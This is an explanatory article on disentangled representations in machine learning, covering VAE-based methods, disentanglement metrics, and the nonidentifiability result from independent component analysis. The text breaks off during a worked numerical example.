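# Disentangled representations: why they need inductive biases, and why concepts are now sought after training

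## What is a disentangled representation, and why did researchers want one?

A disentangled representation is an encoding of data in which each underlying property of the data has its own coordinate. For instance, a neural network that processes pictures of a single object might summarise each picture as two numbers, one for the object's position and one for its size. Machine-learning researchers have pursued such encodings since at least the early 1990s, mostly hoping that networks could learn them from unlabelled data. The idea draws on earlier theories of how brains handle sensory signals.

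Researchers usually assume that data are generated in two steps, which *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes. First, a short vector z is drawn at random from a distribution P(z). Its entries are the factors of variation, properties that vary independently, or nearly so, across the data and help to generate them. Then an observation x is drawn from a distribution P(x|z). The observation is usually much larger than z (a modest image of 64 by 64 pixels already contains 4,096 numbers). Nobody observes z. A network computes from x a vector of numbers r(x), its representation, and researchers hope that r(x) makes the factors explicit.

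Whether that hope is reasonable depends on identifiability and inductive bias. Factors are identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines them, up to unimportant changes such as listing size before position or measuring position in centimetres instead of pixels. An inductive bias is anything apart from the data that makes a learning method prefer one solution to another that fits equally well, such as the network's architecture or a penalty during training. Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone do not identify the factors, so learning them from such data also requires an inductive bias.

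### Coordinates and directions

Suppose a set of images shows a white disc on a black background, and only the disc's horizontal position z₁ and size z₂ vary. The raw pixels contain information about both factors, but the brightness of any given pixel depends on both at once. We can compare two networks that each reduce an image to two numbers.

- The separate code is r = (z₁, z₂).
- The mixed code is r = (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂).

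The separate code is disentangled in the strict sense, since each coordinate responds to only one factor. The mixed code is entangled because changing either factor changes both coordinates. For example, it represents a disc at position 3 with size 1 as (4, 2). Moving the disc to position 4 changes the code to (5, 3), while enlarging it to size 2 instead changes the code to (5, 1). A first coordinate of 4 could by itself mean position 3 and size 1, position 1 and size 3, or any other pair with the same sum.

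Yet the mixed code has lost nothing, and it hides the factors only thinly. Adding and subtracting its coordinates gives them back:

z₁ = (r₁ + r₂)/2 and z₂ = (r₁ − r₂)/2.

Both factors are therefore linearly decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the coordinates recovers each one, in this case exactly. For any number of factors, if r = Az for some invertible matrix A, then z = A⁻¹r, and each row of A⁻¹ holds the weights for reading off one factor. Position still varies along a straight line in the mixed code, in the direction (1, 1), and size along another, in the direction (1, −1). The code lacks axis alignment because these directions do not lie along the coordinate axes.

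How much this matters depends on whether one has labels. With the true positions of two suitable discs, one can solve for the two weights and use them to compute position from the mixed code of any other picture. If one has only the codes, there are two numbers per picture, and nothing indicates that their sums and differences would be more meaningful than the numbers themselves.

### Where the two aims came from

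Researchers' interest in separate coordinates came from physiology. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) proposed that relay stations in the nervous system recode incoming signals to reduce their redundancy while losing comparatively little information. Redundancy here means the share of a channel's capacity that the message does not use.

That hypothesis concerns efficient packing and does not explain why an animal would benefit from having independent variables. *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes* (Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison, 1989) gave a reason. To judge whether an event predicts reward or punishment, an animal needs to know how often the event happens anyway. If its internal variables are independent, it can calculate this for any combination of them by multiplying their probabilities. For example, the probability of a large disc on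 the left is the probability of a large disc times the probability of a disc on the left. With twenty yes-or-no variables, the animal needs to store only twenty probabilities instead of more than a million. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow wrote that the original hypothesis had put too much weight on compression and on saving neurons. I think this criticism does not apply to the 1989 argument, which relies on neither.

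Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, proposed a way for a network to learn a code whose symbols are statistically independent. A code is factorial if the input can be reconstructed from it and the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its code symbols. Schmidhuber paired each code unit with a small predictor that learns to predict the unit's output from the outputs of all the others, while the unit learns to make its output unpredictable. In the preferred version, the predictors minimize the squared prediction error and the units maximize it. One example in the paper is close to the later idea of a factor. If several objects move independently, neighbouring pixels of one object are correlated, so a factorial code should use different symbols for the positions of different objects. The experiments were toy problems, and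 Schmidhuber suspected that finding factorial codes might be intractable in general.

A code can have independent coordinates without having one factor per coordinate. Independence constrains only the statistics of the code, not how its coordinates relate to the factors that generated the data. If position (z₁) and size (z₂) are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, then z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ are also independent, so a code that mixes the two factors this way meets the condition as well as one that separates them.

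Talk of factors became common with deep learning. Desjardins, Courville and Bengio used the example of faces in *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012). Identity and expression both affect the pixels, and identity may well have the larger effect. A system built only to recognise expressions could discard identity, but a representation that kept the two separate could be used to recognise either. Bengio, Courville and Vincent extended this reasoning to other tasks in *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field. They argued that, because it is hard to know beforehand which features a later task will need, the most robust approach is to disentangle as many factors as possible and discard as little information as is practical.

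Later papers, including *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024), credit Bengio and colleagues with the most widely cited definition, in which a change in one dimension of the representation corresponds to a change in one factor and no change in the others. The review was looser in places. It allowed, for example, that an object's position in space needs a group of numbers. Bengio's essay *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) explained disentangling differently. It said that a simple transformation of the representation, such as a linear one, should predict the factors, and ideally should depend on only a few elements. The mixed code fully satisfies the linear part. Axis alignment enters only through the ideal of using few elements. That ideal matters little with two coordinates, but with a thousand it can mean using three of them instead of all.

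The linear part had its own history in neuroscience. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) asked why object recognition is hard. As a face varies in pose, position and size, the images it can cast on the retina form a curved surface in a space of about a million dimensions, one for each cell that carries signals out of the eye. The surfaces of two different faces do not cross, but they are crumpled together so that no plane can separate them. The information needed to tell the faces apart is present, but in a bad format. On this account, the visual system flattens the surfaces and pulls them apart, stage by stage, until a plane can separate them. A single neuron can implement such a plane by adding up weighted inputs and applying a threshold.

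DiCarlo and Cox had evidence from the inferotemporal cortex, the highest stage of this pathway in monkeys. Linear classifiers could identify an object's category from the firing of about 200 neurons there, despite changes in the object's position and size, and more powerful classifiers did not do substantially better. The same linear classifiers failed on an equally large population of simulated neurons from the first cortical stage. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* later reported a similar progression in recordings from rats.

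DiCarlo and Cox wanted a plane to be able to separate categories, but they also wanted something close to a stronger property, the ability to recover continuous quantities with a weighted sum. They rejected the idea that each neuron should respond only to an object's identity. A population of such neurons would shrink each surface to a point, losing the object's pose, position and size. Neurons that also respond to these properties can leave all three readable from the population, as in the mixed code, where each coordinate mixes several factors but each factor still has its own direction.

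### What researchers hoped to gain

Bengio's essay described disentangling as "almost like pre-solving any possible task" relevant to the data. The most direct benefit would be learning from fewer examples. To sort discs into large and small, a learner with the separate code only has to find a threshold on one number, whereas a learner with pixels must first learn to measure size. The essay cited an artificial task, from work by Gulcehre and Bengio, on which deep networks and every other general-purpose method they tried had failed. The task became feasible when the input was completely disentangled, which shows how much the format of the input can matter. But people had supplied that format, because unsupervised training on the raw images did not separate the factors well enough.

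Researchers also hoped that disentangled representations would transfer between tasks. Different tasks often depend on overlapping sets of factors, so a representation that isolates those factors should be useful for more than one task. Bengio and colleagues pointed to two transfer-learning competitions in 2011 that representation-learning methods won. Those wins are evidence for learned representations in general, but they don't show whether disentangling was responsible.

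Other hopes concerned people more than learning algorithms. Somebody could inspect a disentangled network one coordinate at a time and give each a name. Locatello and colleagues also listed the ability to remove irrelevant factors, to intervene on a chosen one and to answer counterfactual questions, such as what this picture would look like with a larger disc. Control over image generators follows from the same ability. So, some researchers hoped, would fairness: if a person's sex had a coordinate to itself, a lender could delete that coordinate before scoring an application. (Deleting it would not help much if other factors, such as occupation, were correlated with sex.)

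Some of these benefits do not require axis alignment. In the mixed code, anybody who knows the direction for size can enlarge the disc by one unit by adding 1 to the first coordinate and subtracting 1 from the second. They can also remove size by removing everything along (1, −1), whereas deleting either coordinate would damage both factors and leave some trace of each. Interpretability suffers more, because a person who reads the mixed code one coordinate at a time finds only blends of the factors and needs labels or some other help to find the directions.

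### Why no definition won

Locatello and colleagues noted in 2020 that no formal definition was widely accepted. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) described the definitions as "quite entangled", and *Rethinking Disentanglement* (2024) repeated that none was widely accepted.

The word "disentangled" covers several properties, and a representation can have some without the others. In 2018 Ridgeway and Mozer, and independently Eastwood and Williams, each proposed three. In Ridgeway and Mozer's terms, a representation is modular if each coordinate responds to at most one factor, compact if each factor occupies only one coordinate or a few, and explicit if a simple readout recovers the factors. The mixed code is perfectly explicit but not modular. A code that stored position twice, as (z₁, 2z₁, z₂), would be modular and explicit but less compact than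 it could be. The 2023 meta-analysis treats modularity and explicitness as the two defining properties.

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) observed in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* that the field disagreed about what counts as a factor, whether a factor may take up several dimensions, and whether the axes must be unique. To settle these questions, they proposed defining factors through transformations, as physicists do with symmetries. In their example, an object on a grid can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour, and each of these changes leaves the other two properties alone. The changes form a mathematical group G, which splits into independent subgroups, one for each kind of change.

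Let f be the map from states of the world to representations. The definition first requires that f respect the transformations: for every transformation g and every state w,

f(g·w) = g·f(w).

Changing the world and then encoding it must give the same result as encoding it first and then applying a matching change to the code. The space of codes must also split into independent subspaces, each of which changes under only one subgroup of transformations.

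This definition resolves some of the old questions. Colour may take up one dimension (hue) or three (red, green and blue), because the definition does not fix the number of dimensions. Rotations of an object in three dimensions, however, do not split into a separate factor for each axis. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order, so rotations about the three axes are not independent and have to share a subspace.

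Higgins and colleagues also stated that the subspaces need not line up with the coordinates. If we treat the disc's position and size as quantities that can shift freely, the mixed code therefore counts as disentangled, because a change of position moves it only along (1, 1) and a change of size moves it only along (1, −1). The same code is not disentangled under the strict coordinate-wise definition.

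The symmetry-based definition requires someone to first specify how the group splits into subgroups. Higgins and colleagues acknowledged that a group may also split into subgroups that mix position with colour. They called such a split unnatural, assumed that a useful one was given, and left finding it to future work, suggesting that an agent might discover it by acting on the world. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argued that such interaction is necessary. *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020) still reported no known practical method for learning such representations.

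## How were networks trained to separate factors without labels?

Researchers disagreed about definitions, but most of the methods they built between 2016 and 2018 were variants of the same network, the variational autoencoder (VAE). Kingma and Welling introduced the VAE in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) as an efficient way to fit models with unobserved variables to large datasets, not as a way to separate factors. The later methods mostly kept the network and changed the quantity that training maximises.

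### The variational autoencoder

A VAE compresses an image x into a short random code z and then rebuilds the image from that code.

1. An encoder network computes two numbers for each coordinate of the code, a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ.
2. The VAE draws the coordinate at random as zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ, where εⱼ is noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. A decoder network turns z into a probability distribution over images, for instance by giving each pixel a probability of being white.

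The noise εⱼ does not depend on the network's weights, so ordinary gradient-based training can adjust μⱼ and σⱼ despite the randomness. After training, researchers usually drop the noise and use the means as the representation r(x).

Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the data:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The reconstruction term, E[log p(x|z)], is high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. The KL term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far q(z|x), the distribution of codes for the image x, is from the prior, p(z). The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The prior is a fixed distribution in which every coordinate independently follows the standard bell curve.

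For a single coordinate, the KL term is ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1), measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has a KL term of zero, but it is pure noise. To record a disc's position precisely, the encoder might give one image μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, which raises the term to about 3.8 nats. Storing something in the code lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the KL term.

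Even the plain VAE tends somewhat to separate factors, because its prior has independent coordinates. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, noted that this had been observed on simple data such as MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but not on more complex images.

### A heavier penalty

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, strengthened the tendency by multiplying the KL term by a number β greater than 1:

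E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

They derived this formula by seeking the best reconstruction that keeps the KL term below some limit. They reasoned that if independent factors generated the data, the most efficient code under a tight limit should also have independent coordinates. *Early Visual Concept Learning* (2016) had already used neuroscience to justify pressures towards low redundancy and independence, much as Barlow had.

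Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, used pictures of a blurred spot whose horizontal and vertical positions varied. The plain VAE spread these two factors over four coordinates, and small changes to its code sometimes made the spot jump or appear twice. With β = 150, the network used two coordinates, and small changes moved the spot smoothly. Their explanation is that a heavy penalty makes the noisy codes of different images overlap, so the decoder often confuses one image with another. This confusion causes the least error when similar images have neighbouring codes.

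The price was blur. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, traced it to the KL term, which is the sum of two quantities once one averages it over the data:

E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))] = I(x;z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

q(z) is the distribution of codes averaged over the whole dataset. The identity follows from multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm. The mutual information I(x;z) measures how much a code reveals about the image it came from. The other term is the divergence of q(z) from the prior. Reducing that divergence makes the coordinates more independent, which was the aim of β-VAE, but β penalises the mutual information just as heavily and so removes detail that the decoder needs. Higgins and colleagues had found that disentanglement rose and then fell as β grew. With too little capacity, the code can no longer hold all the factors separately.

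### InfoGAN rewarded information

A different kind of network also provided evidence that penalising information might be a mistake. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) builds on generative adversarial networks, in which a generator turns random numbers into images while a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. This training does not determine how the generator uses any particular random number. InfoGAN therefore sets aside a few of the generator's inputs as a code c and trains another network to recover c from the image. Training rewards the generator when this recovery succeeds, which raises a lower bound on the mutual information between c and the image.

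For MNIST, InfoGAN used one variable with ten possible values and two continuous ones. The ten-way variable came to select the digit, and after someone had matched each of its values to a digit, it classified images with a 5% error rate. The continuous variables controlled slant and width. Training used no labels, although the choice of a ten-way variable clearly relied partly on knowing that there are ten digits.

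Kim and Mnih cited InfoGAN as a reason to doubt that disentangling requires an extra penalty on mutual information. The comparison is loose, as they acknowledged, because InfoGAN's mutual information is between chosen codes and generated images, while the VAE's, written I(x;z), is between real images and inferred codes. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still described the role of I(x;z) in disentangling as controversial.

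### What the successors to β-VAE changed

Burgess and colleagues left the KL term whole and relaxed the limit on it during training. Their method, which others later named AnnealedVAE, maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − γ |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|,

with γ large enough (they used 1,000) to hold the KL term close to a target C. The target starts at zero and rises.

The idea came from an experiment on dSprites, a set of 737,280 black-and-white images that Higgins and colleagues had made to test disentanglement. Each image shows a square, an oval or a heart, and the set covers every combination of shape with 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical ones. Burgess and colleagues gave a simplified model the true factors and measured how much information about each one it passed on as C rose from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats it passed on only position, because misplacing a shape by a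 few pixels ruins a pixel-by-pixel match. It began to pass on size at about 6 nats. The reconstructions had the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8. Slowly raising the target C should therefore let a VAE learn the factors one after another. Part of their explanation for why each new factor should get its own coordinate was that the encoder adds independent noise to each one, which later proved very important.

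FactorVAE and β-TCVAE instead add pressure only on the dependence between coordinates. The measure of dependence is the total correlation,

TC(z) = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)⋯q(z_d)),

the divergence between the average code distribution and what that distribution would be if its d coordinates were independent. For two Gaussian (bell-curve) coordinates with correlation ρ it equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²). That is zero at ρ = 0, 0.14 nats at ρ = 0.5 and 0.51 nats at ρ = 0.8.

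A penalty on total correlation can help with the disc from the previous section. Suppose position and size independently follow bell curves with variances 9 and 1. Their sum and difference then have a correlation of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. A code that uses the sum and difference has a total correlation of 0.51 nats, while a code that keeps position and size separate has none, so the penalty favours the separate code. But if the network rescales both factors to the same spread before mixing them, the correlation disappears and the penalty no longer distinguishes the two codes.

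Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that the divergence of the average code from the prior itself splits into the total correlation and Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)), which depends only on how each coordinate is distributed by itself. They claimed that β-VAE had worked because it penalized the total correlation, and their β-TCVAE applies the weight β to that part alone. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE subtracts an extra γ TC(z) from the ordinary VAE objective. Since that objective already subtracts the total correlation once, FactorVAE is equivalent to β-TCVAE with β = 1 + γ.

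The two methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, since computing it directly would take a pass through the entire dataset. FactorVAE takes a batch of codes and shuffles each coordinate separately across the batch, which breaks any dependence between coordinates. A discriminator learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones, and its output D(z), the estimated probability that a code is real, yields the estimate E[log(D(z)/(1 − D(z)))]. This estimate was consistently too low, although the true total correlation still fell during training. β-TCVAE uses a formula that reweights the codes in each batch, which is also biased but needs no second network.

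The earlier DIP-VAE, by Kumar and colleagues, uses a simpler penalty. It penalises the difference between the covariance matrix of the codes and the identity matrix, which pushes the coordinates to be uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Variant I applies this to the means μ(x), and variant II applies it to the sampled codes. When the code has more coordinates than the data has factors, variant I forces every coordinate to vary from image to image, which can split one factor across several coordinates, whereas variant II lets the spare coordinates contain only noise. Zero covariance is a weaker condition than independence. For example, if z₁ follows a standard bell curve, then z₁² − 1 is uncorrelated with z₁ but completely determined by it.

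Researchers are still extending this family of methods. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) combines β, a rising capacity C and a total-correlation penalty in one objective. At particular settings, this objective reduces to that of the VAE, β-VAE or FactorVAE.

### Scores for disentanglement

Researchers at first compared these methods mostly with latent traversals, in which they changed a single coordinate of a code, decoded the result and looked at how the picture changed. Traversals can expose a failure, but judging them is slow and subjective, so researchers needed numerical measures.

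Higgins and colleagues proposed a measure now called the BetaVAE score. To compute it, one picks a factor, such as size, and generates pairs of images that match in size but differ at random in everything else. One encodes both images of each pair and averages the absolute differences between their codes over many pairs. Any coordinate that represents size should have an average difference near zero. A linear classifier learns to predict the shared factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score.

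Kim and Mnih found a flaw in this procedure. If a code captures all the factors but one, the classifier can identify the missing factor by elimination, because none of the differences is near zero when that factor is held fixed. They showed a β-VAE that did not encode rotation but scored 100% when shape was left out of the test. Their FactorVAE score also holds one factor fixed, but it divides each coordinate by its usual spread, records only which coordinate varied least, and predicts the factor from that coordinate by majority vote.

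The mutual information gap (MIG) of Chen and colleagues requires no classifier. For each factor v, one finds the two coordinates that carry the most information about it, subtracts the runner-up's information from the leader's, and divides by the factor's entropy H(v):

(I(z_best; v) − I(z_second; v)) / H(v).

A factor's score is the difference between the information that the best and next-best coordinates carry about it, divided by the factor's entropy. The MIG is the average of these scores. For example, a factor with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits. If the best coordinate carries 1.5 bits about it and the next best 0.3, the factor scores (1.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.6. For the mixed code of the disc, with bell-curve factors, the gap is zero because the sum and the difference are equally informative about position. The code therefore gets the lowest possible MIG, even though weighted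 sums of its coordinates recover every factor.

Kumar and colleagues' SAP score (separated attribute predictability) also uses the gap between the two best coordinates, but it scores each coordinate by how well it predicts the factor by itself, using a straight-line fit for continuous factors and thresholds for categorical ones. They pointed out that one coordinate can still capture several factors when the SAP score is high.

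*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) scores such properties separately. Its method, usually called DCI, trains a model to predict each factor from the whole code and records how important each coordinate is to each prediction. Disentanglement corresponds to Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity, completeness corresponds to their compactness, and informativeness is the prediction error. With two factors, a coordinate's disentanglement is one minus the entropy of how its importance is divided between them, so a 50–50 division scores 0 and a 90–10 division scores about 0.53.

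All these scores require the true factors, and the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores also require images in which a chosen factor stays fixed while the others vary. Training therefore used no labels, but the whole procedure sometimes did. Higgins and colleagues recommended choosing β with their score if some labels were available, and by inspecting traversals otherwise. Kim and Mnih called for a score that did not need the true factors, because unsupervised methods are most useful for data whose factors are unknown.

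### What the original papers reported

The field relied on computer-generated pictures because it needed to know the true factors. Besides dSprites, researchers used 3D Shapes, which has 480,000 coloured scenes that vary in object shape, size, viewing angle and three colours. 3D Chairs has 86,366 renderings of 1,393 chair models, and 3D Faces has 239,840 grey images of synthetic heads under varying pose and lighting. In the sets that contain every combination of factor values, the factors are independent by construction. CelebA, with about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, was the usual realistic test. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) later introduced harder versions of dSprites, including one with patches of Munch's *The Scream* as the background.

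The first results looked excellent. On dSprites, β-VAE with β = 4 reached a BetaVAE score of 99.23%, against 61.58% for the plain VAE and 73.5% for InfoGAN. DC-IGN, which used partial supervision, scored 99.3%. In traversals on chairs, β-VAE had separate coordinates for viewing angle, width and leg style, and could draw an armchair on an office-chair base, a combination absent from the data. On faces it separated viewing angle, elevation and lighting. But principal component analysis, a classical method that finds uncorrelated linear directions, scored 84.9% on dSprites, well above the VAE and InfoGAN. This should have prompted caution, because Higgins and colleagues themselves observed that such directions do not generally line up with the factors.

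Kumar and colleagues then tested β-VAE and DIP-VAE on dSprites with two scores.

| Method | BetaVAE score (%) | SAP score | Reconstruction error per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 81.3 | 0.04 | 0.0017 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 80.7 | 0.08 | 0.0032 |
| β-VAE, β = 60 | 95.7 | 0.55 | 0.0113 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 98.7 | 0.19 | 0.0018 |
| DIP-VAE-II, weak penalty | 95.3 | 0.22 | 0.0023 |
| DIP-VAE-II, strong penalty | 98.0 | 0.53 | 0.0079 |

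DIP-VAE-I had the best BetaVAE score and reconstructed images almost as well as a plain VAE. Its SAP score was far below that of β-VAE with β = 60, and the traversals were consistent with the SAP scores. The table also lists a BetaVAE score of 80.7% for β-VAE with β = 4, whereas Higgins and colleagues had reported 99.23% on the same images. The classifier used to compute the score may explain part of the gap, since Kim and Mnih found that the score kept rising the longer they trained the classifier.

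By Kim and Mnih's own measure, FactorVAE did better than β-VAE on dSprites, with a best average score of about 0.82 against 0.73 at a similar reconstruction error. Both methods found position and size but had trouble with rotation and shape. On 3D Shapes, the best runs of both scored a perfect 1.00, but across random starting points both often failed to separate shape from size. A more stable version of InfoGAN did badly on dSprites, learning only size. Eastwood and Williams instead found InfoGAN ahead on 200,000 images of a teapot, with a disentanglement score of 0.75 against 0.67 for the VAE and 0.66 for β-VAE. They used a different architecture and a different score, so it is hard to say which difference reversed the order.

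Chen and colleagues provided the main evidence that independence was what produced disentanglement. When results were averaged over 40 random starts for each setting of β, β-TCVAE models with lower total correlation had higher MIG scores, and removing the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference. Kim and Mnih had called low total correlation necessary but not sufficient, because a code that ignores the image has a total correlation of zero. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) later used other methods and a different score, SAP, and found no strong correlation between that score and the total correlation of the mean codes.

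On CelebA, β-TCVAE learned 15 attributes that Chen and colleagues could name, including baldness, face width and fringe, although moustaches shared a coordinate with glasses, and smiles shared one with shadows. They also reported that, on the data with known factors, the better half of the β-TCVAE runs scored well but the other half could still do poorly, even though the runs differed only in their random initialization. Locatello and colleagues later examined this variation by training more than 12,000 models.

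## Why can unlabelled data not determine the true factors?

The paper that reported those 12,000 models also contains the proof that unlabelled data alone do not identify the factors. The proof draws on independent component analysis (ICA), a branch of statistics concerned with recovering independent sources from observed mixtures. Whether one can recover the sources depends largely on whether the mixing is linear.

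### Linear mixtures

Suppose two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, so that each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices. In symbols,

x = As,

where x holds the recordings, s the sources and A the weights. One observes only x and wants both A and s.

Some ambiguity is unavoidable. Forré (2026) sets out the harmless changes in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*. For example, listing the voices in the other order, or doubling a source and halving its weights, doesn't alter the recordings. The question is whether any other ambiguity remains.

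If the sources are Gaussian, a lot remains. Two independent sources that follow the standard bell curve have the joint density

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2).

The joint density of two independent standard Gaussian sources depends only on the distance from the origin, so their scatter plot is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. If Q is a rotation, Qs is another pair of independent standard Gaussian sources. Since As = (AQᵀ)(Qs), these rotated sources with the weights AQᵀ produce recordings with exactly the same distribution. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) also gives a counting argument. Apart from its mean, a Gaussian distribution is determined by its variances and covariances. Two recordings have two variances and one covariance, but A has four entries, which leaves the angle of rotation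 undetermined.

Other distributions lack this symmetry. If each source is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the scatter plot is a filled square. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent. At the right-hand corner the second coordinate must be zero, while in the middle it can take its full range of values. Someone given only the diamond can recover the sources by rotating it until the coordinates are independent again, which happens only when the square is upright. Four rotations achieve this, and their results differ only in the order and signs of the sources.

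One way to find the right angle uses excess kurtosis, a number computed from fourth powers that is 0 for a Gaussian variable and −1.2 for a uniform one. For independent sources of variance 1, and weights wⱼ whose squares add up to 1, Forré derives

kurt(Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ) = Σⱼ wⱼ⁴ kurt(sⱼ).

A single uniform source has a kurtosis of −1.2. An equal mixture of two has 2 × ¼ × (−1.2) = −0.6, which is closer to the Gaussian value of zero. One can therefore find a source by looking for the direction in which the kurtosis is furthest from zero. With Gaussian sources the kurtosis is zero in every direction, so it cannot distinguish a source from a mixture. Other methods can still recover a non-Gaussian source whose kurtosis is zero, such as a variable that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

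*Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (Comon, 1994) gives the general rule. If at most one source is Gaussian, any invertible linear transformation of the recordings that makes its outputs independent recovers the sources, up to order and scale. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) traces the condition to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. By that theorem, two weighted sums of the same independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. The sources can still be recovered when one is Gaussian, because an undetectable rotation needs at least two Gaussian sources.

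### Nonlinear mixtures

The pixel values in an image are not weighted sums of its factors. When a white disc moves across a black background, a pixel in its path goes from black to white and back to black. A weighted sum of the disc's position and size cannot reproduce this. Disentangling is therefore closer to nonlinear ICA, where x = f(s) and f can be any smooth, invertible function.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that the linear result fails when the mixing function is unrestricted, because there are then always infinitely many ways to transform the data into independent components. They constructed families of such solutions, which differ by much more than order and scale.

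Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti explain the difficulty with a construction that Darmois published in 1952. Given any two observed variables x₁ and x₂, it defines a new variable

g(ξ₁, ξ₂) = P(x₂ < ξ₂ | x₁ = ξ₁).

Given two observed variables x₁ and x₂, we can construct a variable independent of x₁ by taking the percentile of x₂ among cases with the same x₁. For example, people's heights and weights are correlated. Suppose we keep each person's height and replace their weight with its percentile among people of that height. At every height these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they are independent of height, and height and relative weight count as a pair of independent factors. But we could also have kept weight and replaced height with its percentile among people of the same weight. We could even have started with body-mass index, or nearly any other smooth combination of height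 and weight, and constructed an independent partner for it. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this an absurd case, because on the basis of independence alone any observed variable could be one of the independent components.

Non-Gaussianity no longer helps either. Once a component is a percentile, we can stretch it to follow any continuous distribution. So even knowing the exact distribution of each source would not identify the sources, because we could construct other components with the same distributions.

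### The theorem of 2019

Locatello and colleagues extended this result to disentanglement. Their theorem concerns two or more independent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) whose distribution has a density, which excludes discrete factors. For any such z, infinitely many one-to-one functions f map the set of possible factor values onto itself and have two properties.

- The new variables f(z) have exactly the same distribution as z.
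- The derivative ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is nonzero for every i and j, at almost every point.

The condition on the derivatives means that every new coordinate depends on every original factor. Locatello and colleagues therefore call z and f(z) completely entangled.

The proof builds f in four steps.

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, g(zᵢ) = P(factor i ≤ zᵢ). The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
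2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of the standard bell curve. The results are independent standard Gaussians, so their scatter plot is a round cloud.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The cloud keeps its distribution, but each coordinate is now a mixture of all the factors.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, coordinate by coordinate. This restores the original distribution.

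Only step 3 mixes coordinates. The other steps act on each coordinate separately, so by the chain rule ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is the matrix entry Aᵢⱼ times a positive number. The derivative is nonzero because Aᵢⱼ is nonzero.

Locatello and colleagues show that there are infinitely many such functions by using matrices of the form A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is any vector of length 1 with no entry equal to 0 or ±1/√2. With three factors and v = (1, 1, 1)/√3, for example, the diagonal entries of A are 1/3 and all the others are −2/3.

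The proof also shows why linear ICA can recover uniform sources but nonlinear ICA cannot. Two independent uniform sources fill a square, and only a nonlinear map can turn that square into a round cloud, where every rotation is undetectable because it leaves the distribution unchanged.

### A worked example

Suppose a disc's position and size are independent, and we express both as percentiles. The point (0.9, 0.5) then stands for a disc of median size that lies further right than 90% of discs. Both factors are already uniform, so step 1 changes nothing. For step 3 we use

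A = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [1, −1]],

which replaces two numbers with their sum and difference, each divided by √2.

| Position and size | After step 2 | After step 3 | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (1.81, 0) | (0.97, 0.50) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (0.91, −0.91) | (0.82, 0.18) |

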